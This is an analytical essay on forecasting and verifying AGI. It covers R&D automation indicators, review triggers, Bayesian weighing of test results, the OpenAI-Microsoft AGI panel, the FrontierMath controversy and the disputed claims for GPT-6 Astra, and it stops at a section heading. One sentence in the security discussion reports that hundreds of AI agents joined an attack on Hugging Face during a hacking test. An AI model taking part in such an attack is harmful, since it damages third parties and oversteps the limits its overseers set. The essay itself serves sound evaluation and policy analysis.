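If AI systems take over much of AI research, progress could speed up and every other forecast would need revising. Sarma and colleagues therefore call the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude models "lead" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August.

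Two readings are too few to establish a trend. If the share keeps rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it will pass 50 per cent around February 2027. But shares often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If the share follows a standard S-shaped curve through the two readings of 1 and 26 per cent, it will pass 50 per cent in October 2026.

Anthropic also measures itself, and it used its own models to make the ratings. Like a developer judging its own claim to AGI, it has an interest in the result, and outsiders cannot tell whether this has affected the figure. The figure also depends on what the developer chooses to count. If AI agents write 900 routine scripts while people design 100 experiments, the agents do 90 per cent of the tasks but perhaps little of the difficult thinking. Anthropic's claim in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that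 Claude writes over 80 per cent of the company's merged code is open to the same doubt.

An outside check was less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but they suggest that carrying out experiments and producing acceptable research are separate abilities, and a single percentage could hide the difference.

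Only developers can see most of the relevant records. Sarma and colleagues want developers to track how many experiments AI agents run and for how long, how often the agents make mistakes, and which kinds of problem people give them. Companies will be reluctant to publish figures that could help competitors or attract regulators, so Sarma and colleagues also want them to record the data in a standard format. A third-party evaluator could then check a random sample of projects without publishing the details. Evaluators can also set agents research-engineering tasks, which requires no company records, but success on these tasks does not show how much real research the agents do.

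### RAND's indicators and triggers

For a wider view, Sarma and colleagues propose five groups of indicators:

| Group | What to watch | Their reading in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on new problems | Tests that are hard to pass from memory | Well below experts on the most novel tasks |
| Automation of AI research | Share of tasks automated, and contribution to new ideas | Large help with programming, but people direct the research |
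| Economic use | Productivity, and use beyond first trials | No visible effect on national statistics |
| Investment in computing | Cost of training a model, and whether spending more still helps | $100 million to $1 billion for the largest models |
| Security-related abilities | Tests of hacking, biology and autonomous operation | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations |

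Some of these readings were out of date within months. One of their examples of a novel task was FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the benchmark's hardest tier in September. In security, METR reported in August that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, which suggests more than a limited ability to carry out operations.

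The economic evidence has changed much less. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40 per cent of the largest companies were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. Investment kept growing, and Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. That figure covers far more than training runs, so it does not show whether larger runs still produce better models. When OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in September, it said that people still set its research priorities.

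Sarma and colleagues also suggest two triggers for rethinking any plan that assumes AGI is far away. The first is an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Nobody has shown this yet, as METR's highest measurement is at least 16 hours, or about two working days. Anthropic thinks systems could manage tasks lasting weeks in 2027 if the trend continues. The second trigger is AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent is about half that threshold, but it covers only one company, and work that Claude "leads" may not be the same as work that AI has "substantially automated".

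Elsewhere in the report, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated tests meant to last for years, and policy changed little after any of these results. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances. The two positions are compatible if a trigger requires a review but leaves the decision to the reviewers. Officials could still ignore the review's findings.

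The type of trigger should also suit the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what a model can do before its release, because a dangerous ability matters as soon as it exists. Governments can base help for workers on job losses and wages, provided they have built the necessary programmes beforehand.

### One trigger in detail

The trigger for long software projects could look like this. The details are illustrative.

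| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Quantity | 50% time horizon for software projects that the model completes without help |
| Threshold | 80 hours, or two working weeks |
| Who measures | A third-party evaluator with access to unreleased models |
| How often | Every three months, and whenever a developer finishes a new leading model |
| Action | Within 30 days, the government reviews every plan that assumes AGI is more than ten years away, and publishes what it will change |

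A stricter trigger could require 80 per cent success. On the imaginary curve above, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, so the stricter trigger would be met two doublings later, or eight months at four months per doubling.

The evaluator would first need suitable tasks, because 80 hours is five times the task length at which METR's measurements become unreliable. Timing three people on each of ten 80-hour projects would take 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person, even if everyone finished.

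The timetable matters because the quantity grows so fast. Suppose the horizon is 20 hours in January and doubles every four months:

| Month | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| January | 20 hours |
| April | 34 hours |
| July | 57 hours |
| September | 80 hours |
| October | 95 hours |
| Following January | 160 hours |

An evaluator who measures once a year gets 20 hours and then 160, and so learns that models have passed the 80-hour threshold four months late. Measuring every six months is no better in this example, because the July result is still below 80. An evaluator who measures every three months finds out in October, one month late. Real progress is also less smooth, since the horizon jumps whenever a developer finishes a better model. Sarma and colleagues note that four developers released leading models within 25 days in late 2025. Because of these jumps, the trigger also requires a test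 of each new model.

Even a prompt result leaves no time to prepare, so the evaluator needs a lower warning level as well. It is

W = T ÷ 2^(L ÷ D)

where T is the threshold, D is the doubling time, and L is the longest time that can pass between reaching the warning level and being ready. With three months between measurements, one month to run the tests and publish the result, and four months to prepare, L is eight months. If D is four months, then W is 80 ÷ 2², or 20 hours. If D is three months, close to METR's January estimate, W falls to about 13 hours.

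An early version of Claude Mythos Preview already had a time horizon of more than 13 hours when METR tested it in March 2026. If the horizon was 16 hours at that point and kept doubling every four months, the best models passed 20 hours in about May. They would reach 80 hours eight months later, around January 2027, but METR cannot measure horizons that long with its current tasks.

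## Deciding whether a claim of AGI is established

Suppose a company announces that its new model is AGI, and the model then passes a third-party evaluator's tests. How much people should believe the company depends on how likely the claim was to be true before the tests, and on how often systems that are not AGI pass them.

### What a pass is worth

If 100 of 1,000 candidate systems meet the chosen definition of AGI, each system has a 10 per cent chance of being AGI before any testing. If 90 per cent of the AGI systems pass the battery, along with 10 per cent of the others, then 90 AGI systems pass and so do 90 of the other 900. A system that passes therefore has only a 50 per cent chance of being AGI, although the battery gives the right answer nine times out of ten.

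The evaluators can then give everything that passed another battery, equally accurate but with unrelated mistakes, and repeat this with a third:

| Result | AGI | Not AGI | Chance that such a system is AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet tested | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Passed one battery | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Passed two | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Passed three | 73 | 1 | 99% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

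odds after a pass = odds before × (share of AGI systems that pass ÷ share of other systems that pass)

Here the fraction is 90 ÷ 10, or 9, so odds of 1 to 9 become even after one pass and 9 to 1 after two. If a system passes one battery and fails the next, the probability returns to its initial 10 per cent.

The calculation only works if the batteries' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose all 90 false passes happened because both sets of questions had leaked onto the web and the models had memorised the answers. The same models would pass the second battery too, and the chance would stay at about 50 per cent. If leaks explained half of the false passes, a second pass would raise it to about 62 per cent. Every available test of AI ability has flaws, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, so two batteries are likely to share some.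 For example, two batteries of short typed questions could both miss a model's inability to finish a long project.

The error rates are also hard to estimate, because nobody has a confirmed AGI to try the battery on. Evaluators can measure false passes by testing narrow programs and models deliberately trained on similar questions. But if AGI arrives gradually, the difficult cases will be systems that almost meet the definition, and these will pass more often than a chess program would. If 40 per cent of them passed, one pass would raise the chance that a system is AGI from 10 per cent to only 20.

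People will disagree about the starting figure too. With the original error rates, a sceptic who starts at 1 per cent reaches 8 per cent after one pass, 45 after two and 88 after three. Judges could publish the conclusions they reach from several starting figures, so that readers can see how much the tests contribute.

### The costs of false alarms and misses

How sure a judge needs to be depends on what people will do with the verdict. Let p be the chance that the system is AGI, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting as though the system is AGI costs (1 − p) × F on average, and not acting costs p × M. Acting is therefore the better choice when

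p > F ÷ (F + M)

These are three decisions with made-up costs:

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release for three months to add safeguards | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| End payments from one company to another | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Announce a scientific finding | 19 | 1 | 95% |

A needless delay loses the developer three months of sales, but failing to recognise AGI could put a dangerous system in many people's hands before anyone has prepared for it. Delaying release is therefore worthwhile for any candidate with a 10 per cent chance of being AGI, even before the first test. If the system then fails the test battery, the chance that it is AGI falls to about 1 per cent and the developer can release it.

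In a contract, a mistake in either direction gives the same amount of money to the wrong company, so the threshold is close to 50 per cent, though the companies could agree on a higher one to discourage weak claims. A false scientific finding can misdirect years of research and make people doubt the next claim, while waiting for another test usually only delays scientists. So in the example, scientists would need a third pass before announcing that the system is AGI.

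Officials could therefore be right to restrict a system even while scientists are right not to call it AGI. Problems arise when one group uses the other's threshold. A government that waits for a scientific finding will act too late, and a newspaper that treats a government's precaution as a scientific finding will report an AGI that may not exist.

People may disagree about how much harm a wrong decision would do. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept identical forecasts but weigh security against innovation differently. A false alarm can also do far more harm than delaying a product if a rival state reacts to it. This is a reason to begin with precautions that do little harm and are easy to reverse, since weaker evidence is enough to justify them.

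### A ladder of confidence

Judges also need a way to describe how far the checks on a claim have gone. The ladder proposed below combines SETI's reporting scales with the testing methods that AI researchers recommend. No organisation has adopted it.

| Step | What has to happen | Illustrative chance of AGI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer's report | The developer states the definition, the exact model and harness, and every result, including failures | 14% |
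| 2. Outside replication | A third-party evaluator gets the same result with questions the developer has never seen | 60% |
| 3. Different tests | The system passes tests from another team, with different tasks and scoring | 93% |
| 4. Rival explanations | Evaluators look for other causes of the results and find none that fits | 98% |
| 5. Panel review | Judges with no stake in the outcome examine the evidence, hear objections and publish a decision | Depends on what they find |

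The percentages again start from 10 per cent. The developer's report adds little because a company may announce success whether or not it has succeeded. The table assumes that developers would report a pass for 90 per cent of AGI systems and 60 per cent of the others. Steps 2 and 3 use the error rates of the batteries above and assume that the batteries' errors are independent. At step 4, the search for rival explanations correctly rejects 80 per cent of the remaining systems that are not AGI, but wrongly rejects 10 per cent of those that are. In practice, judges may know these rates so poorly that they can report only which step a claim has reached, without a percentage.

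The search for rival explanations is the step most like the work on BLC1. If a system plays unfamiliar planning games better than most adults, it may have trained on very similar games, its harness may be doing the planning, or someone at the company could even be helping it. To test these explanations, evaluators can write new games, remove parts of the harness and run the model on machines that its developer cannot access. They should list the explanations before they start and invite critics to add to the list.

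Critics could abuse this invitation by finding a new objection every time. *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence, but what is AGI* (O'Brien, 2024) reports a similar complaint from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. He thought that people twenty years earlier would have accepted GPT-4 as generally intelligent, and that they now wanted to change the test. A fair rule would let critics propose new explanations for a result at any time, but not a new definition of AGI. For example, they could suggest that the questions had leaked, because that challenges the evidence. If they said that an AGI must also be able to cook, they would be making a different claim, which evaluators can test separately.

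A claim can also move down the ladder. If an evaluator discovers that the supposedly hidden questions at step 2 were already on the developer's servers, the claim rests only on the developer's report until someone repeats the test.

### The OpenAI-Microsoft panel

The only prominent attempt to appoint judges for an AGI claim was in a commercial contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and the companies agreed that Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI. The contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. The wording became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI.

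OpenAI's board was to decide when a system met the definition. As O'Brien explained, such a decision would have cut Microsoft off from selling the technology, so OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights under the contract by its own judgement. A later agreement reportedly added the $100 billion profit test. That figure was the maximum total profit that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*), so the test measured when those investors had earned their full return.

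In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, whose board had previously had the final decision. Microsoft also had an interest in the outcome, since the same deal gave it about 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake that Fortune (2025) valued at about $135 billion.

OpenAI (2025) announced what depended on the verdict:

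- *Payments.* OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- *Research secrets.* Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft was also to keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and its cloud service, Azure, was to remain the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's models to other companies' software until then. The verdict on AGI now mattered less, because Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if they were AGI.

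The companies left most of the procedure undefined, at least in public. They did not name the panel's members, explain who would choose them or give criteria for the verdict, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* pointed out. They also did not say how sure the panel had to be. On a podcast with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, Altman made clear that the two men did not share a definition of AGI or a timeline for it, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Nadella had earlier dismissed companies' claims to have reached an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

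The announced procedure also began only when OpenAI declared AGI. The panel could therefore reject a mistaken declaration, but if OpenAI had built a qualifying system and had not declared it, nothing in the announcement allowed Microsoft or the panel to start the procedure.

In a joint statement with Microsoft in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed, but published neither. The terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April removed the reason for having a panel, because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

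Willison and The Decoder both said the AGI clause was gone. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the panel, so it may still formally exist, but none of the published terms now depends on it. The companies have never announced a verdict. The change was probably sensible for a contract, because two companies can agree on whether a date in 2030 has passed much more easily than on whether a system is AGI. It also means that nobody tried the one procedure that would have required outsiders to judge a developer's claim.

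### FrontierMath

Even a well-chosen panel depends on its tests, which a developer can compromise long before the panel meets. This appears to have happened with FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced it in November 2024 as a set of hundreds of unpublished problems developed with more than 60 mathematicians. The leading models solved less than 2 per cent of them.

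On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent of the FrontierMath problems. Around the same time, Epoch AI first disclosed in its paper that OpenAI had supported the work. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known this. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email anyone about the problems. Most people had apparently assumed that no AI company would see them.

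Besiroglu replied on LessWrong that Epoch AI had made a mistake by not negotiating harder over its contract, which had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. He added that OpenAI had promised not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. One contributor answered that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, since it was unclear how anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

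Other readers noticed that OpenAI could benefit without breaking the promise by testing many versions of a model on the problems and keeping the changes that raised the score. The final model would then do better on FrontierMath than on equally hard problems elsewhere, even though it had never trained on the answers.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the solutions except those for a 50-problem "holdout" set still in preparation. It would also see that set's questions. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

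The economist Paul Romer thought the holdout set was an illusion. His *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* argued that if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay others to do the same, a chance its competitors would not have. Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had written that he believed the 25 per cent score, though he could not vouch for it yet, and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie. Romer answered that scientists have no such incentive because they lose their careers if caught, but a company racing to dominate a market may profit from a lie that lasts only a few months. His argument shows why anyone judging such a claim should not rely on a company's reputation, but he had no evidence that OpenAI had lied.

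He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently. Epoch AI did test the released version in April 2025, and the model solved only about 10 per cent of the problems (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). The gap could have innocent explanations. According to BusinessGhana, Epoch AI noted that the two results might come from different sets of problems, one of 180 and the other of 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3, found that the released model was different and used less computing power at every setting. The new test therefore neither confirmed nor refuted OpenAI's claim about the model it had announced in December, and that claim stayed at the "developer's report" level of the ladder.

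Outsiders also need to check the test's answers. Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample of the problems reviewed again, and about one in 20 contained errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of what had become a set of 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the set.

By contrast, Epoch AI's later project, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, collects problems that mathematicians have not yet solved, so no company can obtain the answers in advance. Programs check the proposed solutions. Epoch AI charges for access to these programs but promises not to give anyone exclusive access.

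### Conditions for a sound panel

Developers know their models best but have too much to gain or lose to certify their own systems as AGI. Sarma and colleagues want ongoing evaluation done outside the leading AI companies, and name METR, Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the organisations that already do part of this work. A government body could have the legal power to demand access, but its government may want to announce that its own country has reached AGI first. A panel drawn from several kinds of institution would be harder for any one of them to control, provided it meets five conditions.

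1. *Membership.* The panel should publish its members' names, as Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* does for the mathematicians who helped select the open problems, and should also explain how it chose them. It needs specialists in machine learning, mental testing, statistics and security, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same flaws. If seven members each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 97 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same faulty test, the majority is no more reliable than one member.

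2. *Conflicts of interest.* Members should hold no shares in the developer or its competitors, and should not work for any of them during the review or for some years afterwards. The developer could pay a fixed fee into a common fund before testing begins, so that nobody's income depends on the verdict. The panel should disclose who paid for each test and who has seen the questions, to its contributors as well as the public. Aguilera Briones compares a definition from a company that profits from the verdict to a safety standard that a regulated firm has written for itself.

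3. *Access to the model.* The panel needs the exact version in the claim, with as much computing power as the developer used, and should be able to run it with its own harness. It also needs the records of earlier tests and a way to search the training data for its questions. A model on the developer's servers creates a problem, because the questions have to pass through them. The panel can require a service that keeps no records, or run the model on secure machines of its own. Evaluators who work inside the company could check that it keeps to these terms. Otherwise, the AI researcher Michael Cohen's complaint to O'Brien in 2024 would still apply: "governments only know what these companies decide to tell them."

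4. *Published reasons.* A bare "yes" would be almost useless to anyone with a different definition or threshold. The panel should publish the definition it applied, the results for each ability, its confidence, and the arguments of members who disagreed. It may have to withhold live questions or security details, but it should describe what it has withheld and why. It also needs a verdict of "not established", which means only that the evidence is too weak, as well as one for systems that clearly fail.

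5. *Appeal.* The developer should be able to challenge a verdict, and so should others whom it affects, such as a business partner or a government. Different judges should hear the appeal, within a fixed time, and temporary precautions should stay in place meanwhile. Countries that import AI systems have a particular interest here, because they may otherwise have to accept a threshold that another country's companies have chosen. Aguilera Briones calls the ability to contest, certify and revise such thresholds "definitional sovereignty". Outsiders should also be able to ask for a review when a developer has made no claim at all, which the OpenAI-Microsoft procedure apparently did not allow.

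## A worked case: the AGI claims for GPT-6 Astra

No such panel existed in September 2026, when the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia made the most prominent claims so far that AGI is here. OpenAI and several outside groups have published test results for the model in question, GPT-6 Astra, so anyone can work through the steps a panel would have taken.

### What Brockman and Huang said

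OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, briefed reporters for the launch on 3 September. He said that when people look back and ask when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model", and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He also said "I think we're there", but left readers to decide whether Astra qualified (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

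The technology writer Siegler quotes an account of the briefing at which someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. In that account, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

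Jensen Huang, the CEO of Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." He congratulated OpenAI and said that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more coming. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* gives the post in full. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he deleted an earlier version, which gave the number of chips as 300,000.

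Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, so Huang had a financial interest in the claim.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web says that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but his quoted remarks do not include it. The phrase would not have helped much, because it leaves open which humans it means and what the system is smarter at, questions that Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney,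 raised with Information Age.

Huang had used other standards before. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed testing for AGI by whether an AI could start a technology business and build it up to a value of $1 billion, and Huang told him that AGI was already here (Fortune, 2026). Fox Business reports that Huang and Nvidia have also defined AGI as top marks in professional exams. If AGI was already here in March, it cannot have arrived with Astra six months later unless Huang had changed his standard.

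OpenAI's launch post does not call Astra AGI. Altman had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also thought it was "sort of" here. Without a stated definition, the claim that Astra is AGI did not qualify for any level on the ladder of confidence, but some of the test results did.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on private games with two harnesses and published both sets of scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

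With the Standard harness, which is the same for every model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own method of managing context, the material a model has available while it works. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when a game runs long. The foundation ran each version at six levels of reasoning effort:

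| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Using the adapter, and with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best Standard score. The model was the same throughout, so the gap comes from what it could remember. A person playing under the Standard conditions would forget the game every few moves, except for what they had written down.

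Only the Standard score is comparable across models. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. When both models use that harness, Astra leads Sol by 55 points rather than 92, which is still a very large improvement. A footnote in the post says that OpenAI's own harness changes two settings to match real use and does not target the test. Sol might also have gained from those settings, but the table does not show how much.

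The adapter score may be the fairer one for comparing Astra with people, since the human players kept their memories between moves. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human players cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

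The low Standard scores suggest that Astra mostly worked the games out as it played, because memorised solutions should have helped it with either harness. The scores do not rule out training on large numbers of similar games.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet.

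### The other scores

Most of the other published scores come from OpenAI. Artificial Analysis, an outside benchmarking company, produced the last two in this table.

| Test | What it covers | Astra | For comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | Claude Fable 5.1: 87.8% | OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% | Claude Opus 5: 70.2% | OpenAI |
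| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 59.3% | Claude Opus 5: 55.5% | OpenAI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software and system administration | 57.9% | Claude Fable 5.1: 55.8% | OpenAI |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks with many steps | 41.4% | Claude Fable 5.1: 31.4% | OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | Claude Fable 5.1: 65.0% | OpenAI |
| Intelligence Index | A mixture of general tests | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1: 66 | Artificial Analysis |
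| Coding Agent Index | Programming | 67 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 65 | Artificial Analysis |

Willison (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis's finding that Astra scored no higher than Sol on the Intelligence Index. This is a difficulty for the view that Astra crossed a threshold its predecessor had not. OpenAI printed the same flat score in its own table, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treats the finding as a contradiction of OpenAI's results. An average can stay flat while some abilities improve and others get worse, and Artificial Analysis found that Astra was worse than Sol at customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

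Live Science also reports that OpenAI's figures changed. A draft that journalists received before the launch gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent, but the published page gave 99.9. Both numbers are in the foundation's results, the first at maximum effort and the second at high effort, so OpenAI probably switched to the higher one. Its post says it lists the highest score at any effort. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford University, criticised the changing figures as "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small changes until a peak score appears. The choice hardly mattered here, because the six adapter scores average 98.3 per cent.

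Their complaint is more serious for tests that only OpenAI can run. OpenAI changed Astra's rate of hallucinations, or made-up statements, on an internal test from 4.2 per cent to 2.0 and then back. Artificial Analysis, using its own measure, got 51 per cent for Astra and 92 per cent for Sol. Both companies found a large improvement, but their rates for Astra are very different, presumably because they ask different questions and count different things as errors.

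### Older tests of general intelligence

On 10 September, a week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence since Alan Turing's time. ARC-AGI-3 was the most notable test that outsiders had run on Astra itself.

The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers cannot explain through its design. Relying on older results is reasonable for the Turing test, since GPT-4.5 had already done so well on it, but it is riskier for other tests because a newer model can be worse than an older one at some things.

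The society says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on the remaining dimensions. Its list of proposals includes the coffee test, a test in which a robot takes a university degree, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which asks how many human jobs a machine could do. OpenAI's launch results cover none of these. The missing results do not show that Astra would fail, though a model without a robot body could not attempt the coffee test.

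The society also included ten tasks from a 2024 bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus is a scientist and well-known sceptic about current AI, and Brundage is a more optimistic policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They treat success on at least eight of the tasks as strong evidence of general intelligence.

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus says that ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what the best humans achieve. The easiest include following the plot twists of a film the system has never seen. The hardest include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a scientific discovery of Nobel calibre. He and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

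In a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called Astra a genuine advance when it came out but wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. A brief news summary, 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that he credited Astra with one or two, which is still far short of eight.

The standard is also much higher than ordinary human ability. Four of the ten tasks require performance at the level of the best humans, and a system must complete at least two of those to reach eight, which hardly anyone could do. One reader told Marcus that the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Passing would therefore be strong evidence of AGI, but a system that fails might still match a typical adult.

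### A verdict under each definition

If strong performance across many subjects is enough for AGI, Astra is AGI. But Chen, Belkin and colleagues had made the same argument about earlier models months before, so by their definition AGI already existed before September. Marcus rejects that definition. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written before Astra, he argues that although a general intelligence would do well on benchmarks, high scores do not show the flexibility and reliability that make an intelligence general.

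It is not established that Astra meets definitions of AGI based on a profile of abilities. OpenAI's launch results do not include scores on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, or compare Astra with a human sample on Google DeepMind's ten faculties. The ability most in doubt is long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Astra can now keep notes and search its earlier work in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Brockman told Stratechery that he considers the choice between storing memories internally and storing them on a scratchpad a detail. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the notes a workaround. The ARC-AGI-3 results give that view some support, because Astra at maximum effort lost more than a third of its score when it had to rely on its own notes.

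Astra's case is strongest under definitions based on efficient learning. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has met the efficiency part for one kind of game, if efficiency means the number of actions. But the test doesn't account for what a model learned before the game began, and Chollet's definition requires both players to start with equal prior knowledge. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers only a specific part of human intelligence. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra can acquire any skill a human can.

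To count as AGI under OpenAI's Charter, a system must outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the public evidence that Astra does so is weak. Astra completed well under half of the business tasks in AutomationBench. Artificial Analysis ranked it lower than it had ranked Sol on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. These scores do not prove that Astra falls short, because people might not complete all the tasks either, but OpenAI has published nothing that shows Astra outperforming people in most occupations.

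Contrary to Marcus, the research firm Forrester says in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that the first of four stages of AGI is here. It describes a system at this stage as working within a specific domain under close supervision, which would count as narrow AI under most other definitions.

Walsh said he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but such failures would rule out AGI only under a definition that requires a system to match every human ability. Rebecca Johnson thinks nobody can judge whether Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough. She is right about "AGI" as Brockman and Huang used the word, but less so about the individual definitions, several of which are clear enough to show what evidence is missing.

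### Proofs by other models

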